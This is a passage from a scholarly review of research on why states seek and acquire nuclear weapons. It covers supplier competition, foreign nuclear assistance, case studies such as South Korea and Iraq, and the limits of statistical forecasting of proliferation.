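Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains why suppliers shared their technology much more freely in some decades than in others. She assumes that suppliers mainly want market share, whereas Kroenig thinks they provide sensitive technology for strategic reasons. When many suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against one another to get lower prices, better equipment and weaker inspections. The great powers, which she calls "thwarters", try to prevent this by organising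 suppliers into a cartel. This is easiest when there is only one great power. With two or more, it gets harder as their rivalry intensifies, and is hardest with three or more intense rivals.

India benefited from this competition in the 1950s. Gheorghe says Homi Bhabha visited Moscow in 1955 while the Americans were arranging a reactor deal, then left the Americans unsure what the Soviets had offered. India also let Britain know that France was interested, and got a better reactor design from Britain on better terms. American reprocessing technology later helped India separate the plutonium for its 1974 test. The United States and the Soviet Union then worked together to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is Gheorghe's main example of an effective cartel.

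| Period | Great powers | Gheorghe's prediction | New nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, intense rivalry | Steep growth | 7 |
| 1975–90 | Two, mild rivalry | Slowdown | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | No net growth | 1, offset by South Africa's disarmament |

The fit is weaker than it looks, because Gheorghe dates the market's emergence to the early 1950s. The United States and the Soviet Union already had the bomb by then, and Britain tested one in 1952, so competition among suppliers cannot explain those three cases. She also counts India as a nuclear state from 1974, but in both sets of dates that Way and Weeks used, India was still pursuing a weapon until 1987. If India belongs in the period from 1975 to 1990, three states acquired the bomb in those years, as many as between the market's emergence and 1974 (France, China and Israel).

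The states that were still trying to get the bomb provide better evidence for Gheorghe. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, and no state that began in the late Cold War to seek a weapon, or the ability to build one quickly, acquired the bomb. In a later book, *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe names Brazil and Iraq as latecomers that faced disciplined suppliers. But both are on Kroenig's list of twelve recipients of sensitive assistance, six of which first received it after 1976. China or Pakistan, both then outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, helped four of these six. The cartel evidently reduced trade in the most dangerous technology but did not stop it.

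Romania is one of Gheorghe's test cases. Its prime minister came close to the pure supply-side view in 1967, when he told Soviet leaders that his country did not intend to build nuclear weapons because it could not, adding, "If it could, it probably would." Romania bargained with suppliers on both sides of the Cold War. Canada's offer was so generous that the head of its reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978 Romania bought French equipment that could separate plutonium, but it then stopped buying from the West because new rules would have opened all its facilities to inspectors. Gheorghe credits the stronger cartel with ending Romania's ambitions in the 1990s. But Romanians had overthrown Ceaușescu in 1989, and a new government might have lost interest even if the technology had been easy to buy.

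### South Korea in the 1970s

President Nixon's 1969 message that Asian allies should do more for themselves alarmed South Korea, and in 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. President Park Chung-hee decided he needed at least the ability to build a weapon quickly. According to Gheorghe, his government approached Canada for heavy-water reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium, and France for a reprocessing plant. In 1975 American intelligence analysts estimated that South Korea could have a weapon within ten years.

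Washington first offered Seoul a share in a multinational reprocessing centre. The South Koreans were enthusiastic because they hoped to play the offer off against the French one. The Americans noticed this and turned to the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw its offer if compensated, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless Seoul cancelled its purchase from France.

The United States also threatened Seoul directly, saying it would withhold funding for the reactors it had already sold to South Korea and end all nuclear trade. In December 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned that the reprocessing plan could endanger the whole partnership, including security ties. In January 1976 Seoul began to back down, and the French deal collapsed that year.

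France's withdrawal reduced supply by removing the plant that would have separated the plutonium. The warning about the alliance targeted demand. Canada's threat targeted both, since it restricted a useful reactor to make Seoul reconsider a different purchase. The threat to American reactor funding similarly used control over supply to make the weapon less attractive.

Debs and Monteiro expect a threat of abandonment to stop a weak ally from seeking nuclear weapons. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that such a threat works if the ally depends heavily on its protector and believes that it will keep the protection if it complies. Gerzhoy studied West Germany. He argues that its leaders never fully trusted American protection and gave up seeking the bomb because Washington threatened to withdraw that protection if they did not.

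South Korea clearly met the first condition, but American policy soon put the second in doubt. In 1977 President Carter announced that he would withdraw the remaining American ground troops, although Seoul had given up the French plant. He later suspended the plan. South Korean scientists then experimented with uranium enrichment, and President Chun Doo-hwan ended the country's efforts only around 1981. Gheorghe attributes Chun's decision to a lack of alternatives, though Chun had recently taken power in a coup and also wanted American support.

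Gheorghe treats the case as a success for the suppliers' cartel, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its guidelines only in January 1976, the month Seoul started to give way, and in her account Moscow did not join in pressuring Seoul. American influence over three allies is probably enough to explain the result. Gheorghe argues that threats to abandon an ally are likely to fail if it can still buy the technology, whereas Gerzhoy's theory implies that South Korea was too dependent on the United States to risk abandonment. Washington threatened abandonment and worked to block the technology at the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more, and the case cannot settle the disagreement.

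### Could any outcome refute these theories?

A theory that includes suppliers, seekers, allies and enemies can explain almost any result after the fact. If a state builds the bomb, one can say that its protector was too weak to stop it or needed it too much, and if the state gives up, that it foresaw enough pressure. Gheorghe comes close to this when she says that North Korea and Iran, which got enrichment technology from Pakistan, are exceptions that show how effective the cartel was, because they had to go outside it. But if obeying the cartel and evading it both count as evidence of its success, nothing a state does could show that the cartel failed.

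The more specific claims are easier to test. Coe and Vaynman would be wrong if the superpowers had regularly protected states that resisted the NPT, or if enforcement had worked even when most states refused to comply. Narang's theory would be weakened if vulnerable states without a protector often sprinted openly for the bomb. Gerzhoy's explanation of West Germany would fail if the country's leaders had trusted the American guarantee and willingly forgone nuclear weapons.

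In 2019 Gheorghe wrote that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia was already weakening the Nuclear Suppliers Group and would probably lead to a sharp rise in proliferation. Her example was Saudi Arabia, which was seeking power reactors and enrichment technology from competing suppliers. There are still nine nuclear-armed states, but she set no date for the rise, and a programme that began after 2019 might not have produced a weapon yet.

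## Does foreign nuclear help cause weapons programmes?

Kroenig and Gheorghe both treat foreign help as bringing a state closer to the bomb. Much of the evidence is that states that received help were more likely to get nuclear weapons. But governments that want the bomb also seek help, so the same pattern could appear even if the help made no difference. This would be a selection effect, a misleading pattern that arises because the states that received help are not a random sample.

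### Whether the help or the programme came first

Four of the twelve states on Kroenig's list of recipients of sensitive assistance have nuclear weapons today: China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. If the help caused their programmes, it must have come first. The table compares Kroenig's date for the first help with the year each state began to pursue a weapon, using the two lists of dates in Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*.

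| Recipient | First sensitive help | Pursuit began (Singh and Way) | Pursuit began (Jo and Gartzke) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | 1955 | 1956 |
| Israel | 1959 | 1958 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1971 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Pakistan | 1974 | 1972 | 1972 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | Not listed | 1967 |
| Iraq | 1976 | 1982 | 1973 |
| Brazil | 1979 | 1978 | 1978 |
| Egypt | 1980 | Not listed | Not listed |
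| Iran | 1984 | 1985 | 1974, and again in 1984 |
| Algeria | 1986 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Libya | 1997 | 1970 | Not listed |
| North Korea | 1997 | 1980 | 1982 |

All four recipients that have nuclear weapons today had begun their weapons programmes before they received any sensitive help. Brazil, Libya and Taiwan had also begun theirs, according to the lists that include them. A later version of Singh and Way's list adds Egypt, whose programme had ended before France helped it. Only Iraq and Iran may have started after receiving help, and the lists disagree about both. Japan and Algeria received help but, according to these lists, never started a weapons programme.

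Sensitive assistance therefore rarely explains why a state began a programme, though it could still explain why a state finished one. Kroenig's comparison among states that already had programmes suits that question better, because all of them wanted the bomb, though not equally. China, Israel and Pakistan may have been more determined than the rest, and determined governments probably look harder for suppliers.

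### Civilian cooperation

Fuhrmann argues more broadly that ordinary civilian help leads states both to start weapons programmes and to complete them. Engineers in a civilian programme learn to handle radioactive materials, make fuel and predict how neutrons behave, and weapon builders need the same skills. The dissertation cites South African policy-makers who said that their weapons programme came out of a "technological can-do mentality", which Fuhrmann traces to cooperation with the United States. In India, Canadian and American help arrived before officials showed much interest in nuclear explosives. This sequence fits the theory, although China's test in 1964 gave India a separate reason to start a weapons programme.

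To test the argument, Fuhrmann counted the civilian nuclear agreements that entitled each state to technology, materials or knowledge. The count never falls, because a supplier cannot take knowledge back. A Cox model, the kind Kroenig used, estimates how one more agreement changes the hazard of starting a programme or acquiring a weapon. The ranges below cover the results from both lists of programme dates.

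| Change | Hazard of starting a programme | Hazard of acquiring a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| One more civilian agreement | +11 to 12% | +8 to 12% |
| Crossing the industrial threshold | +236 to 325% | +7,500 to 16,200% |
| Having an enduring rival | +751 to 868% | +900 to 1,200% |

Each agreement raises a country's estimated hazard by 11 per cent, and the effect compounds. Argentina went from 15 agreements in 1968 to 23 in 1978. The dissertation puts the resulting rise in its hazard at 88 per cent, which is eight times 11. But in a Cox model each agreement multiplies the hazard, so the rise should be about 130 per cent. Japan had 122 agreements by 2000, which would make its hazard several hundred thousand times what it would be with none. That result is absurd, so the estimate cannot hold for countries like Japan, even if it holds for countries with a handful of agreements.

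The number of agreements is also a poor measure of help. By 2000 Luxembourg had 63 and India had 39, although Luxembourg had not learned more about reactors. The size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Without control variables, one more agreement raises the hazard of starting a programme by less than 2 per cent. Controlling for wealth and danger makes the estimate larger. This is reasonable because rich, safe countries sign many agreements, but the larger estimate is reliable only if the controls are adequate. With Singh and Way's dates, it is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

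Selection is a problem here too. The dissertation finds that states pursuing nuclear weapons are more likely to receive civilian technology. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that suppliers favour their allies, their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies. Concern about proliferation had little effect on their choices. Civilian help, like sensitive help, therefore tends to go to states with dangerous enemies. Help to allies may bias the result the other way, since some allies are under a nuclear umbrella and have less need for their own weapons.

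Fuhrmann tried to solve the problem by estimating two equations together, one for agreements and one for the pursuit of weapons, and reports that the link between the two survived. This method needs a factor that affects how many agreements a state gets but does not otherwise affect whether it wants a bomb. The price of oil and a country's demand for energy are reasonable candidates. But the equation for agreements also includes rivalry with a superpower, which is a strong reason to want a bomb.

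*Spreading Temptation* reports that the link between civilian nuclear help and weapons programmes is stronger among threatened states. Fuhrmann takes this as a sign that the help tempts states to seek weapons, but threatened states are also the most likely to seek civilian help with a bomb already in mind. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to the article in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Kroenig had found no sign that help with reactors brings a state closer to a weapon. Fuhrmann answers in the dissertation that Kroenig recorded only whether a state had ever received help with a reactor, which misses how knowledge accumulates.

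The IAEA provides technical aid as well as inspections. Miller cites a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, which found that states were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons if they had received the agency's aid on the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel. The supplier's motives are probably less of a problem in this study, because an international agency has less reason than a great power to favour its enemies' enemies. But the recipient's motives are still a problem, because a state that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle.

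### Nuclear energy programmes

In 2011 Sagan concluded in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that scholars still lacked robust knowledge about how civilian nuclear power relates to acquiring weapons. Miller's 2017 study of that question counts a state as having an energy programme only if it has a power reactor running or under construction, which leaves out research reactors and agreements that came to nothing.

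By this measure, 28 states had energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 without ever pursuing nuclear weapons. This count somewhat overstates the support for Miller's case, because seven of the states inherited their reactors at independence and four never finished building theirs. But the other 17, including Japan, West Germany and Finland, built and ran power reactors without seeking a weapon.

Miller also lists 17 states that pursued weapons between 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, and 2009. Ten had a nuclear energy programme at some point during the pursuit, but only five had started one before pursuing weapons: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Iran had suspended work on its reactor when it began its weapons programme during the war with Iraq. Only Argentina had a power reactor running by the time its pursuit began, and it may never have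 wanted a bomb.

The next table gives the yearly chance that a state would start a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000.

| Definition of an energy programme | States with one | States without one |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 0.17% (592 country-years) | 0.25% (5,606 country-years) |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% (780 country-years) | 0.20% (5,418 country-years) |

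These percentages represent very few events. States with running reactors started one weapons programme, and states without them started 14. Also counting reactors under construction changes the totals to four and 11. Nuclear energy can therefore look harmless or dangerous in the raw data, depending on how one classifies three programmes.

In the statistical model least favourable to Miller's argument, the odds of seeking a weapon are about 2.7 times as high for a state with an energy programme, an estimate significant only at the 10 per cent level. That model counts reactors under construction and does not control for wealth or industrial capacity. When Miller adds those controls, the odds are only 40 per cent higher, which is not statistically significant, while industrial capacity raises them about sevenfold. In seven of his nine main models, the estimated effect of an energy programme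 is negative. Miller admits that with so few events the tests could miss a real effect. They are better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

The figures for acquisition are just as sparse. Four of the nine states that had an energy programme at the end of their pursuit got the bomb, as did three of the eight that did not. North Korea briefly had foreign-built power reactors under construction before its first nuclear test. If Miller had counted these as an energy programme, the figures would have been five of ten states with a programme and two of seven without one.

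### Why reactors may discourage a bomb

Miller accepts that an energy programme makes it technically easier to build a weapon, but argues that it also has political effects that hinder building one. Foreign contractors, inspectors and visible buildings give intelligence agencies more to watch. Reactors also need supplies, such as fuel, that other states can withhold. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type.

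To test the first effect, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. When a country had an energy programme, analysts underestimated its weapons programme in 15 per cent of assessments and overestimated it in 48 per cent. When a country had no energy programme, they underestimated it in 52 per cent and overestimated it in 15 per cent. Analysts were thus only slightly more accurate when a country had reactors, but much more suspicious. Suspicion may be enough to bring pressure. The United States had sanctions on states with energy programmes in 29 per cent of the years they spent pursuing a weapon, compared with about 9 per cent for other pursuers.

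Sweden's case shows how a country can come to depend on foreign nuclear supplies. In the late 1940s its planners intended the energy programme to help provide the basis for a bomb. But the reactors they planned used American heavy water, and diverting them to military use would have violated the spirit of an agreement with Washington. By 1963 officials had decided that light-water reactors made more financial sense, but these needed enriched fuel from the United States, which came with inspections. In Taiwan, most officials at a 1977 meeting favoured accepting American demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity and Washington controlled their fuel.

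Both countries were on good terms with the United States, and Miller calls such cases easy ones for his argument. Other states built weapons despite these restraints. South Africa used its energy programme to justify the enrichment plant that later made its weapon material. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when it had other priorities.

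Selection may also explain some of Miller's results. Suppliers are wary of selling power reactors to governments they suspect of wanting weapons, and a government that wants to build a bomb in secret may avoid reactors because they attract attention. States with energy programmes may therefore have been less interested in weapons from the start, which would make nuclear energy seem less likely to lead to weapons than it is.

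Miller's study and Fuhrmann's conflict less than their titles suggest. In his 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann found that agreements on nuclear power in particular were associated with the pursuit of weapons. Miller points out that 24 countries in the data signed such agreements but never began building a power reactor. He lists five of these (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) as states that pursued a bomb without an energy programme. Both studies could therefore be right about the correlations. States interested in a bomb may sign such agreements, while states that build power stations mostly have other aims.

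### When help fails, and what happened in Iraq

Some scholars doubt that foreign help reliably speeds up a weapons programme. In *Stop Helping Me* (2013), Alexander Montgomery argues that it can even slow one down, because tacit knowledge does not come with the equipment. Engineers who buy finished machines may never learn to repair or improve them, and can spend years on a design they do not understand. According to Kroenig's list, Libya received more kinds of sensitive help than North Korea did, including a weapon design, but it still had no bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003.

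In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans points out that at least half of the weapons projects launched since 1970 failed outright, although nuclear technology had become easier to get. He blames rulers of states with weak institutions, who tend to interfere with their scientists and so ruin the programmes they want to speed up. Nuclear scientists, he argues, work best when they can follow their own professional standards. In Iraq, one of his main cases, Saddam Hussein's government imprisoned leading nuclear scientists around 1980, including Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom it later put in charge of enriching uranium. If Hymans is right, imported equipment could not make up for that kind of management.

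Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the Iraqi programme was very inefficient, but thinks it came much closer to success. Miller, drawing on her work, says that Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when its programme was dismantled after the 1991 Gulf War. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer also explains the management problem differently, emphasising the weakness of the Iraqi state and questioning how much control Saddam had over his scientists. A ruler's inability to tell whether a project is working may damage it as much as meddling would.

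Her account also bears on why the two lists date Iraq's programme nine years apart. She argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no real weapons programme until Israel bombed its French-supplied reactor in 1981, and that the attack prompted Saddam to start one. If so, 1982 is the better date, and Iraq is a rare case in which sensitive help came before the programme. But then the attack, not the help, would explain Saddam's decision.

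Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium. Its electromagnetic method used imported equipment that was fairly simple and often not subject to export controls, and other governments failed to notice the programme. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq", and judged that the country could not have a weapon by the 1990s unless a foreign supplier soon sold it a large reactor.

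### Which help matters, and at what stage

The evidence that foreign help matters is strongest for sensitive assistance to a state already trying to build a weapon. When Fuhrmann's models include such assistance alongside civilian agreements, it raises the hazard of acquiring the bomb between 5.6 and 7.7 times, close to Kroenig's estimate. The two studies use the same list of recipients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. But the histories of Israel, China and Pakistan show how they used the help, and it is hard to believe they would have finished as quickly without it. Sensitive assistance is a statistically significant predictor of starting a programme in only one of the three models in which Fuhrmann includes it.

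Civilian training and research reactors can also help a state finish a weapon, though the effect may take decades to appear. The Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists and completed a research reactor at Yongbyon in 1965. North Korea later built its own reactor, which produced the plutonium for its 2006 test. Kroenig's list includes North Korea because of technology it got from Pakistan in the 1990s. He does not count the earlier Soviet help as sensitive, but it probably did more for North Korea's first bomb.

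It is much less certain that civilian help makes a government want a weapon in the first place. Fuhrmann's correlation may partly reflect governments that were already considering one, and Miller finds no clear effect of power reactors. A supplier still cannot judge the risk from the recipient's present intentions alone, because nuclear engineers trained under a government with no interest in a bomb will still be there if a later government wants one.

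## What statistical studies can explain and predict

Fuhrmann took his programme dates from two existing lists, and so did Way and Weeks. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way published the first in 2004, and Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke published the second in 2007. Each pair used its own list to study which states seek nuclear weapons and which get them. Gartzke and Kroenig describe the measures behind these lists as the standard set in the field. Much later work relies on the same data and so repeats its mistakes.

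### Two founding studies

*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) sorts states into four categories: having no interest in nuclear weapons, exploring them, pursuing them and acquiring them. It uses two kinds of model. Hazard models, which include Kroenig's Cox model, estimate how soon a state takes a given step towards the bomb. A multinomial logit estimates the probability that a state is in each category in a given year, so a factor can matter a good deal for exploring and very little for acquiring.

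Proliferation was more likely in states that were more economically developed, faced external threats, lacked a great power's security guarantee and had few ties to the world economy. Economic development is a supply-side factor, while threats and the lack of a guarantee are demand-side factors. The finding on economic ties fits Solingen's theory, but a state may also trade little because other countries are punishing it for seeking a bomb.

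Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, divide proliferation into two stages, having a weapons programme and possessing weapons. They measure a state's ability to build a bomb partly with an index of the resources it would need, such as uranium deposits, electricity and trained engineers. Any such index is a rough guide because, as Sagan writes in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, how quickly a government could build a weapon from a given level of technology is still "poorly understood".

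Jo and Gartzke (2007) found that security threats and technological capability helped predict which states had nuclear weapons programmes. Security threats, economic capability and domestic politics helped predict which states had weapons.

### Starting and finishing

The supply-side and demand-side views may be compatible, with demand explaining which states start a nuclear weapons programme and supply explaining which of them finish. If so, Kroenig would find large effects of industry and foreign help because he studied acquisition, while scholars who study governments' decisions would find that threats or leaders matter most.

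Jo and Gartzke's results fit this idea only loosely, because threats and some kind of capability matter at both stages. But a factor can be significant at both stages and still matter much more at one. Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's estimates, expressed as hazard ratios, allow a rough comparison.

| Factor | Fuhrmann: starting a programme | Fuhrmann: acquiring, all states | Kroenig: acquiring, all states | Kroenig: acquiring, states with programmes |
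|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduring rivalry | 8.5 to 9.7 | 10 to 13 | 10.8 (weak) | 4.6 (not significant) |
| Industrial threshold | 3.4 to 4.3 | 76 to 163 | 30.9 | 26.5 |

Having a rival multiplies the risk of starting a programme by about nine and the risk of acquiring a weapon by about ten to thirteen. A state has to start before it can acquire, so rivalry seems to have most of its effect at the start. Crossing the industrial threshold roughly quadruples the risk of starting but multiplies the risk of acquiring by 30 or more, which suggests that industrial capacity matters mainly for completing a programme.

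So the evidence supports the idea fairly well, though the division is not strict. Industrial capacity also makes a state more likely to start a programme, presumably because governments that could not build a bomb seldom try. Rivalry may matter for finishing too, since Kroenig's ratio of 4.6 is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. And a state that starts a programme without a rival must have some other strong reason to want a bomb, so comparing it with threatened states probably understates the effect of threats. The ratios for industry are very high because hardly any state below the threshold acquired the bomb, so reclassifying one country could change them a lot.

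Bleek counted only 17 programmes, and more than 150 states never seriously looked into building the bomb. Explaining why so few states have the bomb therefore mostly means explaining why so few start, and rivalry has the larger ratio at that stage. This favours the demand side only somewhat, because many of those 150 states were too poor for the question to arise.

### How to read a hazard ratio

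Large ratios like these do not show how large the risk itself is. Kroenig's coefficient of 2.093 for sensitive assistance makes a recipient's risk about 8.1 times that of a similar state without assistance, or 711 per cent higher. If, for illustration, a state without assistance had a 0.1 per cent chance of acquiring the bomb in a given year, a recipient's chance would be about 0.8 per cent. A warning that every recipient was about to acquire a weapon would be wrong for more than 99 in every 100 of them that year. Over ten years, a recipient's chance would rise to about 8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the other states. That difference is useful to know, but more than nine in ten recipients would still have no bomb.

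The same kind of ratio adds more to the absolute risk when the starting risk is higher. Fuhrmann and Horowitz describe leaders who were once rebels as 542 per cent more likely, or 6.4 times as likely, to pursue nuclear weapons. Kroenig's ratio is larger, but in the illustration it adds only 0.7 percentage points to the yearly risk. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's ratio adds about 20 percentage points, because the typical leader without a rebel past in their study already has a 4 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons.

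Rare events are hard to predict even with a completely correct theory. Imagine 180 states without nuclear weapons and a correct theory under which 20 of them have a 0.8 per cent chance of acquiring the weapons each year, while the other 160 have a 0.1 per cent chance. On average, each group would produce 0.16 new nuclear states a year. Half of all acquisitions would come from the low-risk group because it is so much larger. The best guess for every state in every year would still be that it will not get the bomb.

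Kroenig's full sample has at most nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years, so a forecaster who always predicted no acquisition would be right more than 99.8 per cent of the time but would miss every new nuclear state. Because no model can improve much on that accuracy, a useful one has to rank states by risk better than chance.

### Bell's test of 31 variables

By the 2010s, scholars had named dozens of factors as causes of proliferation, usually because a coefficient was significant in one set of models. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) took 31 variables that earlier studies treated as significant and used three methods to test whether they explain which states have sought nuclear weapons and whether they help predict it.

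Extreme bounds analysis estimates a variable's effect many times, with different combinations of control variables. If the effect often disappears or changes direction, the original finding probably depended on the researcher's choice of controls. Fuhrmann's estimate for civilian nuclear agreements is sensitive to this choice, since it is much smaller without controls.

In cross-validation, researchers fit a model to part of the data and test how well it predicts the rest. A model that fits only the peculiarities of a few countries will predict poorly for others.

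A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts a random sample of the data by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state has a rival. It can detect that the effect of one factor depends on another, for example that having a rival matters only in industrial states, even if nobody specified that relationship beforehand.

Only a minority of the 31 variables explained the existing pattern well, and even fewer improved predictions. Bell concludes that the findings in this literature are more tentative than scholars typically understand, though he says some variables performed better than others. In their reply to Bell, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, Solingen and Malnight summarise the results more harshly, saying that no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation. They also report his finding that the published models predict little better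 than an extremely simple one.

A result that changes when another scholar picks different controls cannot show whether industry or threats matter more. The comparison between starting and finishing has the same weakness, because it relies on two scholars' choices of controls.

### Why a real cause might fail the test

A variable that fails Bell's tests may still cause proliferation. Suppose some factor is present in half of all country-years and doubles the risk of acquiring the bomb. Out of nine acquisitions, one would expect six with the factor and three without it. But nine tosses of a fair coin give six or more heads about a quarter of the time, so that split would not be statistically significant. With so few cases, tests can reliably detect only very large effects. Bell accepts that a weak correlation does not prove a variable has no effect.

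Solingen and Malnight agree with much of his criticism, although they think most specialists already knew about the problems. They add that scholars may not have enough data to model proliferation with statistical certainty. Splitting each country's history into years produces thousands of observations, but they are not independent. A government that does not want a bomb in 1975 will probably not want one in 1976 either, and one country's decision affects its neighbours' decisions. Kaplow found evidence of such influence in data from 1968 to 2010. Members of the nonproliferation regime were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if there had been more violations recently.

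A good theory can also do poorly in statistical tests because its variables are badly measured. Bell suggests that measures of threat may perform poorly because threats affect nuclear policy only through leaders' perceptions of them. Solingen and Malnight similarly criticize the use of trade to measure a ruling coalition's economic outlook. South Korea traded very little in 1964, when President Park Chung-hee turned it towards the world economy, so a dataset based only on trade would classify his coalition as inward-looking.

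Some causes also work through others. If a dangerous rival leads a state to seek foreign nuclear help, and the help then lets it finish a bomb, a model that includes both factors will show much of the rival's influence as an effect of the help. Most models also assume that a factor has the same proportional effect everywhere. In a standard Cox model, a rival multiplies the risk by the same number in a country with no engineers as in one with a large nuclear industry. But in theories that require both ability and desire, each matters little without the other. Solingen and Malnight argue that models should at least include terms for such combinations.

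These points are fair, but a theory's defenders can also use them to dismiss any test. Solingen and Malnight note that none of Bell's 31 variables measures whether a ruling coalition wants to open its economy. They say that decisions to give up nuclear weapons since the 1970s have been closely associated with decisions to embrace the global economy. Their evidence is Solingen's comparative research, which is vulnerable to the hindsight problem noted earlier.

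Scholars disagree about what to do next. A commentary for Good Authority argued that the new statistical studies had not lived up to their promise because they concentrated on method and neglected theory, history and politics. It also acknowledged that older case studies risked producing many theories, each based on a few countries. Solingen and Malnight recommend combining statistics with detailed case comparisons. They also recommend Bayesian models, which use data to update stated prior beliefs. These models would show the uncertainty more clearly, though with so few cases the results would depend heavily on the prior beliefs chosen.

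Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, are more hopeful about statistics. They designed a model to predict cases outside the data used to build it, and used it to look for "triggers", the conditions under which a state that could build a bomb is most likely to begin a full weapons effort. This question is narrower than which of 180 states will get the bomb, and probably more useful, because it focuses on states where a government's decision would soon make a difference.

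### Uncertain dates

All of these methods take the programme dates as given. *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan 2009) identifies this as the first of five serious problems in the field. The years in which programmes began and ended are ambiguous, yet researchers rarely check thoroughly whether their findings hold under other reasonable dates.

Jo and Gartzke date a programme from the year the top decision-maker authorised it to the year that person ended it. The rule is clear but hard to apply, because governments usually keep such orders secret and some programmes grew out of research that nobody formally approved as a weapons project. Careful researchers can reach very different dates, as with Iraq, where the two lists differ by nine years.

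Acquisition is no easier to date. Hymans writes in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* that analysts traditionally used a state's first nuclear test but have increasingly used the point at which it accumulates a "significant quantity" of fissile material, roughly enough for one bomb. The test measure would leave out Israel, which has never openly tested a weapon, and the material measure would include Japan, which has tonnes of plutonium but no bomb. The choice of measure also affects the debate between supply-side and demand-side explanations, because technical ability will predict acquisition almost by definition if having the material counts as having the weapon.

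Coding choices matter more here than in most fields because nuclear weapons programmes are few and secretive. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* warns that small changes in coding can alter a study's findings. For example, three programmes were enough to reverse Miller's raw figures on nuclear energy. The NPT's effect is also difficult to measure because states choose whether to join.

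The dates have also been used to test government forecasting. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States built a model of how inclined each state is to proliferate. They tested it by "back-casting", which means giving it data from a past year and comparing its prediction with what happened, as recorded in Singh and Way's categories. This is a sensible way to get more test cases, but a correct prediction could be counted as an error if the list misclassifies the country. The PNNL researchers acknowledge that their models are not perfectly calibrated.

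Montgomery and Sagan also complain that datasets leave out prestige and bureaucratic power, the factors that matter most in two of Sagan's three models. They add that scholars often choose a dataset because it is convenient, that some findings only confirm what people already knew, and that others omit information policy-makers need.

The 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan illustrates the danger of relying on ready-made data. It took place in Kashmir a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Standard datasets count a conflict as a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. Kargil's death toll is uncertain, so whether the data for this period include a war between two nuclear-armed states can depend on which estimate researchers use. Montgomery and Sagan think scholars should study such outliers closely, and they caution against applying statistical results to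 policy hastily.

### Have the causes changed?

Most studies assume that the same factors drove proliferation in 1945 and in 2010. There are good reasons to doubt this, since nuclear technology has become easier to get, the Cold War has ended, and the NPT and its inspections now exist. An average over the whole period could therefore be a poor description of every part of it. For example, a factor that mattered greatly before 1970 and hardly at all afterwards would look moderately important throughout.

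Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, uses a version of cross-validation to test the assumption that the causes of proliferation stay the same over time. He fits models to data from one span of years, then checks how well they predict proliferation in other periods. He repeats this with later spans to see when the old models stop working. If the causes had stayed the same, a model fitted to the early decades should predict later decades about as well as the early ones, apart from chance. Kaplow finds that the underlying dynamics have shifted.

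His result may explain part of Bell's. A variable can fail to predict across the whole period because it was never a cause, or because it was a cause for only part of that time. A government that relies on the historical averages may therefore be guarding against the pressures of the 1960s rather than today's.

Kaplow's method leaves even fewer cases to analyse at a time than the studies Kaplow criticises, because each span of years contains only some of the programmes. Some of the apparent change could therefore be noise, especially in recent decades, when few states have sought a weapon. A forecaster today can use the full record, much of which comes from a time when conditions were very different, or the recent record, which contains almost no new programmes.

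## Can uranium enrichment still be denied?

The causes of proliferation may have changed partly because enriching uranium has become easier. Denying states technology works only while a weapons programme needs something that few countries can make. In the 1940s and 1950s that was an enrichment plant, which was enormous, expensive and used a great deal of electricity. A gas centrifuge plant can be small and use little electricity. The dispute over supply controls is largely about whether governments can still keep such plants from states that want them.

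### Secrecy before the treaty

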